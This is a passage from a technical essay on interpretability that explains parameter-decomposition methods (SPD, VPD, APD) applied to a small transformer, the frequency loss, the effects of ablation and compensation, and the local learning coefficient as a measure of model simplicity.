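The frequency loss addresses a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction they read. Counting active subcomponents does not reward splitting such a subcomponent in two. The frequency loss does, because it multiplies a subcomponent's total importance by the logarithm of one plus that total. For a subcomponent that is fully important on 500 tokens, the penalty is 500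 × log₂ 501 ≈ 4,484. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each fully important on a different 250 of those tokens, reduces the combined penalty to about 3,986.

They justify the logarithm with an argument about precision. If a part matters on many tokens, a rounding error in its weights does damage on all of them, so those weights need more precision and therefore more bits. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a part that matters on four times as many tokens needs one more bit per weight.

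### How much of a language model is in use

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 had a mean importance above one millionth, and an average of only 205 had nonzero importance at each token.

Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so SVD would produce up to 18,432 modes. The decomposition gets by with about half as many parts, and in layer 1 with far fewer:

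| | Largest possible rank, all matrices | Subcomponents in use | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 4,608 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Layer 1 | 4,608 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Layer 2 | 4,608 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Layer 3 | 4,608 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The query matrix of layer 1, which serves all six heads, had only 15 subcomponents in use. If the decomposition were exact, at least 98% of the directions available to this matrix would be idle on the Pile.

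It isn't exact, though. The predictions get worse when one keeps only the subcomponents with high importance. The last column below shows how much of the original training it took the model to reach the same loss:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
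| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only about 205 subcomponents per token adds 0.23 nats, or 0.33 bits, to the code length of each token. Over the 52 billion tokens of training, that is about 17 billion bits. Storing all 28 million parameters outside the embedding takes only 0.22 billion bits at 8 bits each. In a two-part code, leaving out the unimportant subcomponents would therefore add far more bits than it saved. The 205 subcomponents account for most of what the model does on a token, but the others also contribute and should not be counted as idle.

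The test with adversarial masks supports the same conclusion. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and to 40.2 after 320. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the model's predictions drastically.

Other results give more confidence that the subcomponents reflect the model's structure. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, and the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. VPD also lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

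Individual subcomponents often have a recognisable function. In layer 1, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that matters at the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output direction so that it promoted the letter "o", which made the model predict surprised faces. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns a small low-rank correction, had fewer side effects than the edit when trained on 947 examples. With 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. Because they chose a task that looked easy for their method, the edit is more a demonstration of the method than a test of it.

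Another example shows how a description can be too short. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. A search that kept only the most important subcomponents found a set of 14 that still predicted ">", but this set failed completely when the optimiser could change the masks of the other subcomponents. A search with adversarial masks kept 162 subcomponents for the similar prediction after "u" alone. The set of 14 does contain parts that matter, since removing two of them from the full model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.046, but it omits much of what the prediction depends on.

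### What the count depends on

The number of parts in a decomposition depends on how one measures description length. In Braun and colleagues' formula, α sets when two components should merge. Suppose that out of every 100 inputs, two rank-one components are both active on 6, and only one of them is active on another 5. With 1,024 components and α = 8, keeping them separate takes 306 bits per 100 inputs and merging them takes 286, so they count as one mechanism. With α = 16, keeping them separate takes 442 bits and merging them takes 462, so they count as two, although the network hasn't changed. If α is zero, all the components merge into one, which is the original network.

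The measure also depends on the architecture. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a computation spread over two layers may get a higher rank than the same computation in one layer, and so look more complicated. An ideal measure would assign both the same complexity.

In SPD and VPD, the weight on the importance loss has a similar role. A larger weight pushes more subcomponents towards an importance of zero but makes the reconstruction worse. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this weight as one of VPD's most sensitive settings, because the decomposition collapses if it is too high and too many parts stay active at once if it is too low. The stable count of 6,500 to 7,000 shows that the result doesn't depend much on how many subcomponents are available, but it doesn't show what happens at other values of this weight. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a function that gives the cutoff for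 every trade-off between length and accuracy, which would make the choice visible but still leave the reader to decide how much detail to see.

A strict adversary can make nearly idle circuits look important. Suppose 1,000 circuits each change a logit by 0.001, half of them raising it and half lowering it, so that the contributions cancel. An adversary that removes all the circuits that lower the logit leaves a total of 0.5. Each circuit is nearly idle, but the group is not, much as interference weights can be harmless individually. For full robustness, VPD would have to classify all 1,000 as important. In their tests, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same masks for every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit accidents in a single text. They give no firm answer on how much robustness is enough, and suggest that it depends on which ablations people want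 to perform.

### Importance comes from ablation

Masking a component partially ablates it, so compensation by other components can distort its measured causal importance. Singular values and effective ranks avoid this problem. In the earlier example with two heads, removing head A does less damage than removing head B, because B compensates for most of A's contribution. If a decomposition keeps only one of them, it reproduces the output better by keeping B. It would then give A a low importance, even though A contributes most in the intact model.

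The masks do prevent the worse mistake of giving both heads a low importance, because removing them together does far more damage. So the decomposition should show that the model needs at least one of the two, even if it identifies the wrong one. Matching activations inside the network, as Braun and colleagues sometimes did, should also help, because B behaves differently when A is missing.

Compensation could affect the subcomponents as well as the importance values, though it cannot affect the original weights. SPD and VPD learn the subcomponents by training with masks, so a model's response to damage can influence how these methods divide its weights.

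Bushnaq and colleagues also report a second measure, the subcomponent activation, which is the signed length of what a subcomponent writes on a given input. It requires an ordinary run of the model but no further ablation. A subcomponent may have a large activation but low importance because later parts suppress its effect. Comparing the two measures helps find such cases.

### Short parameters and long computations

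Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that a short description of the parameters used on an input is not a short description of the computation. Suppose three subcomponents write to the same MLP neurons. Naming them takes only a few bits, but the neurons' outputs depend on the sum of all three, and GELU can turn the same contribution from one subcomponent into a large change or almost none, depending on the other two. An explanation of the computation would have to describe this interaction.

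Their diagrams of the model leave this out. A diagram gives a number for how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but you can't calculate the model's output from it. They took an early look at how subcomponents interact in MLP neurons, and found evidence, which they call far from definitive, that suggests the interactions may be simpler than the worst case. They use rank and frequency as stand-ins for the simplicity of a computation, and know of no general way to measure that simplicity.

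### Counting the directions that the loss constrains

The local learning coefficient measures roughly how many directions in the space of weights the loss constrains near the trained model, without requiring a choice of parts. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the coefficient. Three losses with two weights each show how it counts:

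| Loss above the minimum | Room to move when ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | About 0.01 for both weights | 1 |
| w₁² | 0.01 for w₁, and w₂ is free | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | 0.1 for w₁, and w₂ is free | 1/4 |

An ordinary constrained direction adds 1/2, a free one adds nothing, and a loosely constrained one adds something in between.

In MDL terms, describing the weights precisely enough for n tokens takes roughly λ log₂ n bits. An ordinary constrained direction takes about 10 bits for a million tokens and 18 bits for 52 billion. These lengths replace the fixed 8 bits per parameter in the first example. If the loss constrained all 81,984 parameters removed by cutting the rank from 64 to 8, the break-even point would rise from 656 million tokens to about 1.2 billion.

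Effective rank, by contrast, summarises the singular values of one matrix and does not depend on the loss. Suppose that in the head with W_QK = diag(10, 1), only the two strengths can change, and that their trained values give the best predictions. On texts of A and B, only the weak mode affects attention, so λ is 1/2. On texts of A and C, only the strong mode does, so λ is again 1/2. On a mixture of both kinds of text, λ is 1. The stable rank of W_QK is 1.01 in all three cases.

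The coefficient depends on the data, but it does not show which mode is in use, since it is 1/2 for both kinds of text. Refined versions measure a chosen part of the data or a chosen set of weights, so an analyst can narrow the question down. Braun and colleagues note that APD instead finds groups of inputs that leave the same direction free, without anyone choosing the groups beforehand. They also speculate that a version for selected weights could replace rank as a measure of simplicity, because it might not depend on how a computation is spread over the layers.

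The coefficient λ also doesn't depend on arbitrary choices that affect other measures. Changing the query and key coordinates of a GPT-2 head doesn't change the loss, so the 4,096 weight-space directions that make such changes add nothing to λ.

Nobody can calculate the volume exactly for a large model, so researchers estimate the coefficient λ by sampling weight settings close to the trained ones and averaging how much the loss rises. The estimate depends on how they sample. If later components fully offset a change to a head's weights, the loss doesn't rise in that direction and λ falls. If they offset only part of the change, λ stays the same, but the loss rises less and the estimate may be too low.
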